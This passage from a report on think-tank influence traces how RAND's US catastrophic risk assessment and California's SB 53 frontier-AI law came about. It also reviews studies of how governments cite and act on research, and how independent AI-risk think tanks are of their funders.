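It is hard to show what CLTR changed in Britain, partly because officials there seldom record where a proposal came from. Two American cases are easier to trace because governments asked for the work and the results are public. Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk in 2022, and the Department of Homeland Security assigned it to RAND. California's governor asked three scholars, including a think tank president, how the state should regulate frontier AI, and a state law followed in 2025.

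### A law on global catastrophe

In June 2022, Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, also called the Preparedness Act and the Mitigation Act. The two led their parties on the Senate's homeland security committee. Their draft would have given the president 90 days to set up a committee of senior officials from across the government. A presidential representative and an official from FEMA, the federal disaster agency, would have co-chaired it.

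LegiScan's *US SB4488* (2022) shows that the bill died on the Senate's calendar. But Congress added a revised version to the annual defence act, which became law that December. The version in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* drops the president's committee and makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA responsible. They must coordinate with a long list of officials, which no longer includes the director of national intelligence or the chair of the Federal Reserve. A disaster agency probably has less power than a presidential committee to make the Pentagon change its plans.

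The law requires a report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. The report must include expert estimates of the total risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years, analyses of the most worrying threats, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall. The department must also add to each federal emergency plan a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe, even if much of the country's infrastructure is out of action for a long time. It must then test the strategy in an exercise. The law is the kind of all-hazards policy that Sepasspour later recommended, and it makes a named department responsible.

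It is less clear who wanted the law. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) supports the need for it by citing a survey of catastrophic risks by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, and a report by the government's National Intelligence Council. It does not name any outside group that had asked for a bill. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* supported the proposal while senators were still settling the details, noting that Covid-19 had cost the country over $16 trillion, while the White House wanted only $65 billion to help prevent the next pandemic. But the federation did not claim to have helped draft the bill.

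Documents show that senators used outside research to justify the law. A think tank could plausibly have helped start or pass it, but neither the foundation's survey nor the federation's support shows that one did.

### What RAND delivered

In RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed unclassified research on six dangers and concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade. The Department of Homeland Security, for which RAND runs a research centre under contract, paid for the assessment, though critics have raised concerns about RAND's other donors.

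| Danger | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and observations of nearby objects |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Good on past eruptions, weaker on timing and global effects |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
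| Warming of more than 4°C | Under 1% | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Severe pandemic | Rising for natural outbreaks | Strong for natural outbreaks, poor for engineered ones and laboratory accidents |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Congress had asked for the total risk over 30 years. For the natural hazards, anyone can work out a rough figure from the table:

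supervolcano: 30 ÷ 15,000 = 0.2%

large asteroid or comet: 30 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0003%

The risk of nuclear war is much harder to estimate. An 80% chance over a century is about 38% over 30 years if the risk is steady, but other experts put it close to zero. Not every nuclear war would be a global catastrophe, but the total risk would still depend mostly on which nuclear estimate the analyst chose, even before including a guess about AI.

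Willis and colleagues do not list the 30-year total among the tasks they took on, and they titled one part of the assessment "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". Their caution is reasonable, but Congress had asked for expert estimates, which are somewhat different from the review of published research they produced.

They recommended that "the United States and other countries" use comprehensive risk assessments, fund a coordinated research programme, make plans where the evidence is good enough, talk more to each other, and adapt their planning to uncertainty that research cannot remove. None of the five recommendations specifies an agency, a cost or a deadline, so an official would still have to turn them into policy options.

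A separate, more specific list of possible measures includes stockpiling food and medical supplies in case of nuclear war and pausing AI development until safety protocols exist, but Willis and colleagues recommended neither. They listed no measures for response and recovery after an AI catastrophe because they thought the possible outcomes were too uncertain. Less than a year later, CLTR asked British ministers for specific powers to use in an AI emergency.

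### FEMA after the assessment

The law's deadline was 23 December 2023. RAND announced the assessment in its newsletter on 31 October 2024, five days before an election that brought in a new administration.

FEMA was supposed to help write the emergency strategy and run the exercise, but its own future was soon in doubt. In January 2025 President Trump called for dissolving the agency in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). He also ordered a review due that December. He extended the deadline to March 2026, but a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security then stalled the review, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Shutdown Puts High-Profile Report on FEMA in Limbo* (2026). The review council eventually recommended phasing in its changes over two to three years. A House committee had approved a separate FEMA reform bill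 in September 2025, but no senator had introduced a matching bill when the Congressional Research Service described the council's recommendations.

FEMA may not have abandoned the strategy, since its staff could have worked on it during the upheaval. Documents show that Congress's law led to RAND's assessment, but there is so far no evidence that the assessment made the country better prepared. Such evidence would have to include a plan, an exercise or a budget that used the assessment.

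The next assessment is due by December 2033. A ten-year interval is fine for volcanoes, but it is far too long for AI.

### California after the veto

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI by the state senator Scott Wiener. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

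Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models and did not account for how people used them. He wrote that any California rule "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The same month, he asked three people to prepare a report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank on international affairs.

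In June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues set out eight principles in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, without taking a position on any bill. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach. They argued that companies know most about their own models, so the state should make them disclose what they know and let outsiders check it. They based this partly on the history of tobacco companies, which suppressed research on smoking, and oil companies, which modelled global warming accurately while casting doubt on it in public. They thought independent checks would have helped in both cases, but did not accuse AI companies of similar conduct.

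Bommasani and colleagues also wrote that many companies' terms of service prohibit outside safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw can lose access to the model or face legal action. They therefore favoured a "safe harbour", a legal protection for people who test models in the public interest.

### What the law kept

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law repeats some of the report almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues had called whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing "key instruments to increase transparency". The law's opening findings include the same sentence without "third-party evaluations" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

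An identical sentence is unlikely to be a coincidence, so this is much better evidence than the resemblance between CLTR's proposed biosecurity council and the one Britain set up. The missing words also reflect a change to the bill. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

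| What the report favoured | What SB 53 does | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose how they manage risks and secure their models | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model | Close |
| Outsiders test models, with legal protection | Large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but need not use any | Weak |
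| Whistleblower protection extends beyond breaches of the law | Protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, even if it is legal, but not contractors | Partial |
| Developers must report incidents, and users may | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and the public may report too | Close |
| Officials can update the rules on who is covered | A state department makes recommendations each year, but only the legislature can change the definitions | Partial |

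Bommasani and colleagues also advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technology posed. SB 53 accordingly excludes harm from information people can easily find elsewhere. They also warned against using company size to decide who is covered, because a small firm can build a dangerous model, but the law reserves its strictest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

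The reporting duty is also narrow. A company must report stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the state might not learn that a dangerous model had been stolen until somebody was hurt. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested starting with a tightly defined set of harms, so this limit does not clearly contradict their advice.

The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation while the bill was before the legislature. $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company under the strictest rules.

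### Other influences on SB 53

Much of SB 53 predated the report. SB 1047 had already included the computing threshold for frontier models, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the state senate passed a version 37–0 on 28 May, three weeks before the final report. He widened the bill after introducing it, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Amendments in early September brought it close to the final law.

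The advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Anthropic supported it, partly because it would hold rivals to practices that Anthropic and several other companies already followed. METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies therefore probably shaped the law's requirement to publish a framework as much as the governor's report did.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted the report's warning about company size to argue that the bill covered the wrong firms, while Anthropic cited the same report in support of the bill. This resembles the tactical use that Weiss described, since both sides had their own reasons before the report came out.

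California might still have passed a law like this without the report. New York's legislature approved a similar bill in 2025, with much larger fines. But Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill and asked for better evidence, and a report by experts he had chosen made it easier for him to sign SB 53. He may also have signed it because it was much weaker than the one he vetoed. The report's influence on the law's wording and some of its duties is documented, and it plausibly helped the law pass.

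Carnegie can claim only part of the credit for this. Four of the report's 23 contributors were from Carnegie, including Cuéllar and one of the two lead writers, but all 23 took part as individuals, not for their institutions. GovAI would have a weaker claim. Its researcher Markus Anderljung reviewed a draft in March 2025, which gave him a chance to influence the report but does not show that he did.

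SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and OpenAI has since written a framework to comply with it. The state's first summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports are due from January 2027. Until then, the public can see that companies are publishing documents, but not how many incidents they have reported to the state.

### GCRI's outreach to Congress

GCRI says that in 2018 it led a major outreach initiative to Congress on AI and national security. It had the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff and a budget of about $140,000, which also paid for six research papers. GCRI mentioned the initiative while trying to raise $1.5 million to expand.

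There is no reason to doubt that the meetings took place, but the claim that they affected any particular decision is unsupported. GCRI's short account omits which offices its staff met, what they asked for, and what anyone did afterwards. Such meetings can leave little public trace, and interest in AI was also growing in Washington for many other reasons.

GCRI may have influenced the wording of a law on a different subject. In 2022 the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs described the Portman-Peters bill as covering risks that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization". GCRI's definition uses a similar phrase, "significantly harm or even destroy". Someone involved in drafting the bill may have read GCRI's work or talked to its staff. But other researchers use similar phrases, and influencing the wording of a definition would be a small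 effect.

A cheap initiative can be worthwhile even if it rarely works. A list of what the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked for, including the requests that failed, would help other small institutes decide whether to spend their money the same way.

### When governments ask for the work

A commission solves several problems that think tanks face. RAND knew who would read its assessment and when it was due by law, whereas GCRI had to find its own audience. Officials at FEMA and the department advised RAND on which questions they most needed answered. Commissioned work also leaves records, such as a contract or a governor's request, that make its use easier to document.

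But a paper trail can make a think tank look more influential than it was. Congress had decided that global catastrophic risk mattered before RAND started its assessment, and the department could have hired another organisation to review the same research. RAND's contribution is the difference between its assessment and the one the other organisation would have written. That difference may be small for asteroids, where the evidence is good, and larger for AI, where more depends on the analyst's judgement.

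The client also decides what to ask. Bommasani and colleagues focused mainly on frontier models because they understood Newsom to have asked for that, and they left out AI's effects on jobs. Willis and colleagues covered only the dangers that Congress had listed. The client does not have to act on the work it commissions or endorse it. California's legislators dropped the independent audits, and RAND's assessment carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the department's views.

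A think tank that offers unsolicited advice can address a danger nobody in government has noticed and recommend something the government does not want to hear. Officials will probably ignore the advice. If they do act on it, the think tank's contribution may be larger than a contractor's, because they might not have considered the matter otherwise. That contribution will also be harder to prove, since no contract or request connects the advice to the decision.

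Think tanks can work under contract and also offer advice uninvited. RAND does both, and its uninvited advice includes a strategy on mirror life. The 2022 law does not mention mirror life, and scientists did not publish their long report on it until two years later. The next assessment is not due until 2033, so anyone who wants federal officials to consider the danger sooner will probably have to raise it uninvited.

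## Does research carried to governments change what they do?

RAND's assessment and California's AI law show that research can leave clear traces in policy, but not how often it changes a decision. Some researchers have therefore counted what governments cite in hundreds of thousands of documents. Others have run experiments, giving research to some officials but not others and comparing what the two groups did.

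### Whose documents governments cite

The largest count is in a working paper by Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*. They used the Overton database to collect about 2 million American policy documents, published between 1998 and 2021 by 231 think tanks and more than 100 government bodies. They also traced nearly 1 million citations from these documents to scientific publications. This let them see which documents governments cited and whether those documents cited any science.

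When a government body cited a document with at least one scientific reference, the document most often came from a think tank. Other government bodies were the second most common source, and intergovernmental organisations the third. Cited documents with no scientific references usually came from other government bodies. This pattern held over time and across policy subjects, and was especially strong in Congress.

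This is what one would expect if think tanks carry science into government, but the result is easy to overstate. Of the 81,163 cited documents, 48,944, or 60%, contained no scientific references, so think tanks lead only among the remaining 40%. A single reference puts a document in that group, so a pamphlet with one journal article in a footnote counts the same as a thorough review of the evidence. Kim and colleagues also count the National Bureau of Economic Research as a think tank. The bureau circulates working papers mostly by university economists, so an official who cites one is reading academic research that nobody has rewritten for policymakers.

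Congressional committees produced about 40% of the government documents. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025), which uses the same database, explains that documents from committee meetings are mainly hearing transcripts and witnesses' prepared statements. If a think tank's economist testifies and cites her own institute's report, the database may record Congress as citing a think tank. That would show that the committee heard from her, but not that any member read the report.

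Kim and colleagues also mapped the citations between think tanks. Those that cited science in a larger share of their documents were more central, meaning that other think tanks cited them more and that the ones citing them were also widely cited. This held for think tanks on the left, on the right and in neither camp, after allowing for age, revenue, location and number of documents. The map does not show whether officials paid attention to these think tanks, and the researchers cannot tell whether citing science makes a think tank prominent or whether prominent think tanks cite more science.

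### Partisan citation

The party in control of a congressional committee affects which think tanks its documents cite. Kim and colleagues compared 33,336 documents from House committees and 15,816 from Senate committees. Committees were more likely to cite left-leaning think tanks under Democratic control and right-leaning ones under Republican control. In the House, Democratic majorities were also less likely to cite right-leaning think tanks.

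Think tanks are partisan in their own citations too. Left-leaning ones cited each other about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning ones cited each other a little more than twice as often as they cited the left. Part of this difference comes from numbers, because the researchers classed 72 think tanks as left-leaning and only 49 as right-leaning. If think tanks chose whom to cite at random, the ratios of own side to other side would be:

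left-leaning: 72 ÷ 49 ≈ 1.5

right-leaning: 49 ÷ 72 ≈ 0.7

By this measure, left-leaning think tanks favour their own side by a factor of nearly seven and right-leaning ones by about three. The comparison is crude, since some think tanks publish far more than others, but it suggests that both sides are insular, the left more so. The left has also become more insular over time, while right-leaning think tanks have begun to cite the left slightly more.

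Documents that cite science are more likely to cite think tanks outside their own political camp, especially when the science is highly regarded. These extra citations mostly go to think tanks in neither camp, such as RAND, and left and right still rarely cite each other.

Lerner (2018), in *Getting the message across*, found that members of Congress cited the more ideologically extreme think tanks more often in floor speeches, while committees called the more moderate ones more often to testify. A member giving a speech usually wants support for a position already taken, which is close to what Weiss called tactical use. A committee may want to learn something, or at least to have a witness who can withstand questions from the other party. Lerner's result is compatible with the partisan pattern in committee documents, because a majority can invite the moderates on its own side.

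The two parties also cite different science. Furnas and colleagues examined 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 documents from 121 ideological think tanks. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees, and documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite it as those from right-leaning think tanks. Only 5 to 6% of the cited papers were cited by both sides, compared with the 12 to 13% expected if party made no difference.

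Differences in subject explain only part of this. The researchers matched documents with nearly identical titles and still found little overlap in citations. In one pair on the minimum wage, the left-of-centre Urban Institute cited research on who gains from a higher wage, and the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute cited research on lost jobs. The two documents cited 62 papers between them, and only one appeared in both.

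Trust may be part of the reason. In a survey of about 3,500 congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and other political professionals, 44.1% of Democrats but only 9.9% of Republicans completely trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Furnas and colleagues also caution that Republicans may use other kinds of evidence that the database does not capture. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, helped fund their work, but the data and code are public, so anyone can rerun the analysis.

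The two political sides cite few of the same scientific papers. Furnas and Wang (2026) report, in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, that think tank documents citing at least one paper used by both sides receive about 37% more citations in later policy documents than those citing only one side's science, after allowing for subject, year and think tank. For right-leaning think tanks, the difference is 65%. Papers cited by both sides tend to be older and more highly cited by scientists.

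That is discouraging for research on catastrophic risk, which is young. Papers in computer science, the field closest to AI, receive bipartisan citations at only about 20 to 25% of the expected rate, compared with about 50% in economics and energy. But the data on congressional documents end around 2020, before most members of Congress had given AI much thought, so the pattern may have changed.

None of these studies can show that a citation changed a decision, since an official may have decided first and looked for a reference afterwards. Experiments can test whether the research changes decisions.

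### A talk for Brazilian mayors

The best-known experiment took place at a convention for newly elected mayors in Brasília in late 2016. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors of small and medium-sized municipalities to invite to a 45-minute session. The other 937 were not invited. At the session, an instructor described trials in which letters reminding people to pay their taxes had raised the share who paid, gave the size of the effect and showed a template letter. Mayors who attended also received a short written brief.

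Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and reached someone in 81% of them. In the uninvited group, 32% of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by about 10 percentage points. Tax officials' answers gave nearly the same estimate as the mayors', so the mayors were probably not telling interviewers what they wanted to hear.

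The ten points apply to mayors who attended because of the invitation. Only 37.9% of those invited came, so the effect of an invitation was much smaller:

10.3 points × 0.379 ≈ 3.9 points

The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% range from about zero to 21 points. The session probably worked, but its effect could have been tiny or twice the estimate.

It is also unclear what persuaded the mayors. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some may only have learned that reminder letters existed, and that a recommendation without any research might have worked as well. But a third of municipalities already sent reminders, so the idea was not new, and mayors and tax officials in the invited group still had more accurate beliefs about the letters' effect more than a year later. A third group that received the recommendation without the evidence would have shown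 whether the evidence made a difference.

A second experiment examined how 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, weigh research on programmes for young children. The officials could learn a study's result by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most then moved their own estimates towards the result, although about a quarter did not change theirs. The researchers found no sign that officials discounted results that contradicted what they already believed.

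The officials gave larger studies more weight, but not nearly enough. A Colombian study had about 11 times as many participants as a Jamaican one, and under simple statistical assumptions it should have counted for about 11 times as much, but officials gave it only 1.8 times the weight. They may have trusted the small study too much or the large one too little. A think tank that presents a guess by six experts alongside a large trial should not expect officials to notice how much the two differ in strength of evidence.

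### Who delivers the message

The Brazilian mayors heard the research from an organisation they belonged to, which was working with well-known universities. An experiment in Spain is closer to a think tank's usual situation. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues had two think tanks of opposite ideologies, two newspapers and a research institution send local politicians information about the same policy. The policy was cheap, effective and not obviously left-wing or right-wing, and the researchers randomly assigned which politicians heard from which sender.

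When the sender shared the politicians' ideology, adoption rose by 65% compared with municipalities that received nothing. This is a relative increase, so if 10% of the municipalities that received nothing adopted the policy, about 16.5% of those informed by a like-minded sender would. The same information had no effect when the sender had an opposing ideology. According to a summary by Fundación la Caixa, a Spanish foundation, newspaper articles worked as well as policy briefs.

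This is the strongest evidence that a think tank can change what governments do, because the researchers compared actual adoption and chose the senders at random. It also suggests that partisan citations in Congress reflect more than habit, since politicians ignored good advice on a neutral subject because of who sent it.

The research institution's message had about half the effect of an ally's, and the difference from no message was not statistically significant. The effect may still be real, since smaller effects are harder to detect, but the experiment does not support the common assumption that a neutral messenger persuades everyone. A nonpartisan think tank may resemble the research institution more than either of the ideological senders. A think tank that wants to reach both parties might do better to find a trusted messenger in each.

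What a message leads with may also matter. *Does scientific evidence capture the attention of policymakers?* (Rincón García, 2021) reports an experiment run in April 2018 within a real advocacy campaign aimed at members of the European Parliament. Messages built around ideas attracted more attention than messages built around empirical findings, whatever the member's political group. The attention came more from the announcement of the idea than from the information behind it. Members must open a message before it can influence them, but getting their attention is only the first step.

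### Lawmakers

Unlike a mayor, who can order a reminder letter on their own, a legislator has to persuade colleagues. In the best-known trial with national legislators, *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), Crowley and colleagues offered randomly selected congressional offices help from researchers on child and family policy. Those offices later valued research more as a way to understand issues than offices that received no help did, and the bills they introduced made more use of research.

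The first result is a rare experimental sign of conceptual use, though it relies on staff self-reports. The second is more concrete, but a bill that refers to research may not become law, and most bills don't. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports a later trial by an overlapping team, which looked at whether state legislators used research in public discourse. Public discourse is even further from a decision than a bill is, and Lerner's findings on floor speeches suggest that what legislators say in public is a poor guide to what they want to learn.

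Most other trials also measure outcomes that come well before a decision. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, tested whether state legislators engaged with material about behavioural health. Hoyos, Perez-Vincent and colleagues, in *Improving Officials' Use of Evidence*, gave Colombian municipal officials information on programmes to reduce violence against women and measured their beliefs and stated intentions. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases* describes an online experiment with 232 elected local policymakers in the United States. These outcomes can be measured cheaply and quickly, but an official who intends to adopt a policy still has to find the staff and money for it.

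### What cities keep

The gap between intention and practice is clearest in a study of cities that had already tested a measure. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran with the Behavioural Insights Team between 2015 and 2019. The trials tested "nudges", small changes to the wording or design of a letter or email, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine. From March 2021 onwards, the researchers asked every city department whether it still used the new version.

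These nudges were cheap, city staff had helped to design them, and the evidence came from the cities' own residents. Even so, the cities adopted the nudge after only 27% of the trials.

| Kind of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Negative result | 25% |
| Positive but not statistically significant | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
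| City's contact for the trial had left | 19% |
| City's contact was still there | 33% |
| New message, created for the trial | 12% |
| Existing message, reworded for the trial | 67% |

Whether a nudge had worked in its trial made surprisingly little difference to whether the city adopted it. Adoption was 55 percentage points higher when the nudge reworded a letter the city was already sending than when it required a new one. Rewording an existing letter is easy, but somebody has to send a new one every year, and after most trials of new messages nobody did. Academics and nudge specialists asked to predict the gap had expected 11 points.

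Nobody in the study assigned cities at random to new or existing messages, so the gap might have arisen because departments that already sent letters were better run. But the gap was just as large between departments of the same city, and for emails, which cost almost nothing to send. DellaVigna and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was organisational inertia.

When cities already had a message in use, evidence seems to have mattered a good deal. In those 21 trials, cities adopted about nine of the ten nudges with statistically significant benefits (90%) and five of the other eleven (45%). These numbers are small, so the difference could shrink in a larger sample.

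The researchers also asked city staff what would have helped them to adopt a successful nudge. Staff ranked a decision by their leaders to prioritize the nudge as most helpful, and stronger evidence and reminders as least helpful. The cities achieved about a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting every nudge with a positive effect.

DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and got a similar result. They estimated that the session had persuaded more municipalities that were already sending a reminder than municipalities that were not. This is less certain, because nobody had asked the municipalities what they sent before the convention, and a different model can also explain the figures.

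### Knowledge brokers in health

If officials lack time and staff, a "knowledge broker" who helps them directly might achieve more than a talk or a brief. Health services have tried this more than any other part of government. For *Exploring the function and effectiveness of knowledge brokers* (2015), Bornbaum, Kornas and colleagues searched for every study of brokers in health and found 22. The brokers did much of what think tanks do, including summarising research, running workshops, introducing researchers to officials and drafting policy briefs.

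Only eight of the studies reported whether anything changed as a result, and the reviewers found only two of those rigorous enough to rely on. Their results conflicted. In one, brokers worked with physiotherapists for six months on using four assessment tools. A year later, the physiotherapists knew more about all four tools and reported using three of them more often.

The other was a randomised trial in public health departments, on programmes to promote healthy body weight in children. Some departments received access to a website of research reviews, some also received messages tailored to their work, and some received both and a broker. The broker did not significantly increase the use of evidence in decisions. There were some signs that the broker helped departments that had paid little attention to research before, but staff turnover was high and many people had little contact with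 the broker.

The second trial is more relevant to think tanks, because its brokers came from outside and dealt with policies and programmes, whereas the brokers in the physiotherapy study worked alongside the physiotherapists. This contrast fits the case for secondments, but the two studies differ in many other ways, so they cannot show that being inside made the difference.

Brokers can help with smaller tasks. An Australian programme lets policymakers commission quick reviews of research, and a broker spends an hour helping them rewrite each request. In *Does knowledge brokering improve the quality of rapid review proposals?*, Moore, Redman and colleagues (2017) asked experienced reviewers to score requests from before and after this conversation, without telling them which was which. The average score for how clearly a request defined the review's scope rose from 3.9 to 5.2 out of 6.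 A vague request for help with planning would now include who was going to use the review and for what. The study did not examine whether better requests led to better policies.

Putting research online and waiting for officials to find it looks much less promising. Weber, Armour and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Multiple Methods to Effectively Promote Use of a Knowledge Portal*, promoted a website on screening teenagers for depression, a practice New Jersey had just passed a law to encourage. Search advertisements brought plenty of visitors but cost $147 per policy brief downloaded, and the researchers could not tell whether the downloaders had any say in policy.

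### What carries over to catastrophic risk

Almost everything in these experiments was cheap, familiar and quick to show results. A reminder letter, for example, costs little, offends hardly anyone and brings in money the same year. A national institute for extreme risks would cost millions of pounds, take power from existing departments and, if it worked, produce no visible result. Hjort and colleagues caution that their finding may not extend to expensive, technically difficult or politically sensitive policies.

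The experiment in Brazil does not show that a briefing would raise the chance of a law on pandemics or AI by the same ten points. The mayors could act alone, and a third of their peers had already done so. A legislator convinced by a briefing that laboratories should screen every DNA order still needs a majority, a budget and a department willing to enforce the rule.

The finding about inertia probably applies better here, because it concerns how organisations work rather than the content of the letters. It fits what happened in Britain, where the government lengthened the time horizon of an existing risk assessment but refused to create a chief risk officer. CLTR's request for reports on incidents involving the government's own AI fits less well, because these reports could also have been added to an existing routine, and there is no public evidence that they were.

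A think tank could act on this by looking for an existing government procedure to which its proposal could be added. A biosecurity researcher, for example, might ask for one more question in an existing inspection instead of a new inspectorate. But some of the worst dangers have no such procedure, because no government has dealt with them before. A think tank that proposed only small changes to existing procedures would have more successes to report but might leave the largest risks unaddressed.

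Better evidence may not help much at this stage. City staff had results from their own residents and still let most of the successful nudges lapse. Officials considering an engineered pandemic have only estimates, and halving the uncertainty in Righetti's model would not provide the staff to run a safeguard. Officials might also hardly notice the improvement, since those in Brazil neglected sample size. Careful estimates are still worth having because they can help officials who do act choose the right measure.

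The Spanish result is harder to apply. The study used a deliberately uncontroversial policy, and politicians still listened only to their own side. The sender's identity might matter even more on a subject that divides the parties. Where neither party has a settled view, politicians may judge a newcomer on other grounds, and some may not yet associate a think tank working on mirror life with either side.

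Experiments on national decisions are nearly impossible because there are too few governments. Suppose a third of the fifty American states already have some measure, and researchers brief half the states on it. The briefing would have to raise adoption by nearly 40 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard. Detecting an effect as small as that of the Brazilian invitation would require about 4,600 governments.

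Local governments would provide a larger sample. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, enough to detect an effect of about five percentage points. A think tank could randomly choose which county emergency managers receive a briefing on, for example, feeding people during a months-long power outage, and check two years later which counties had added this to their plans. It could give a third group the recommendation without the research, a comparison the Brazilian experiment lacked, and send half the briefings through the managers' professional association. The results would apply to counties rather than national governments, but they would concern planning for a catastrophe, and the study would not depend on one occurring.

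## How independent and nonpartisan are these think tanks?

In the Spanish experiment, politicians acted on information from an ideological ally and ignored the same information from an opponent. A think tank's independence therefore affects whether officials will listen to it, as well as whether they should.

"Independent" can mean four things. A think tank may be free of government, so that no ministry funds its work or can withhold it. It may be free of the companies it studies, or of a dominant donor, so that it would survive if any one funder left. It may also be free of a shared outlook, which requires staff, board members and reviewers who disagree enough to catch one another's mistakes.

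| | Government | Companies | A dominant donor | A shared outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Mostly free | Partly free | Unclear | Not free |
| CLTR | Mostly free | Mostly free | Not free in 2022 | Not free |
| GCRI | Mostly free | Mostly free | Probably not free | Partly free |
| RAND | Not free | Partly free | Free overall, less so on AI | Mostly free, less so on AI |

These verdicts are rough, and some rest on old figures.

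### Who pays, and who sits on the board

RAND depends most on government, whose contracts have supplied almost all its revenue. GovAI and CLTR name no government among their main funders, but both help place experts in ministries and need officials to keep inviting them.

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. It names Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy as funders, along with many smaller donors who give through online platforms. It does not publish how much each gave. GovAI could probably survive losing Coefficient's money if that were 30% of its funding, but probably not if it were 80%.

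For CLTR, older figures allow a rough calculation. By June 2022 it had received over $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $100,000 each from two other funders, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a page on an online discussion site. An unnamed private foundation had given over £1 million, then worth about $1.2 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's share of these gifts was therefore:

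$2.8 million ÷ $4.2 million ≈ 67%

The same fund has supported GCRI, so three of the four think tanks have had a donor in common.

RAND is too large for one foundation to dominate. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $16 million for work on AI risk, according to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). RAND was already spending $275 million a year a decade earlier, so the gift was probably under 6% of its annual budget. But it could have been a large share of RAND's funding for AI research, which is the share that matters to readers of its AI papers.

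No AI company appears among GovAI's named funders, but GovAI's annual report states no policy on company money, and some of its donors' wealth comes from AI. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit personally from a policy that helps Anthropic, but if the charity keeps the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic's value rises.

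These think tanks also have people in common. Toby Ord, a GovAI board member, was the lead author of CLTR's *Future Proof*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another board member, co-wrote CLTR's 2022 paper on resilience. A third, Helen Toner, runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely in its early years.

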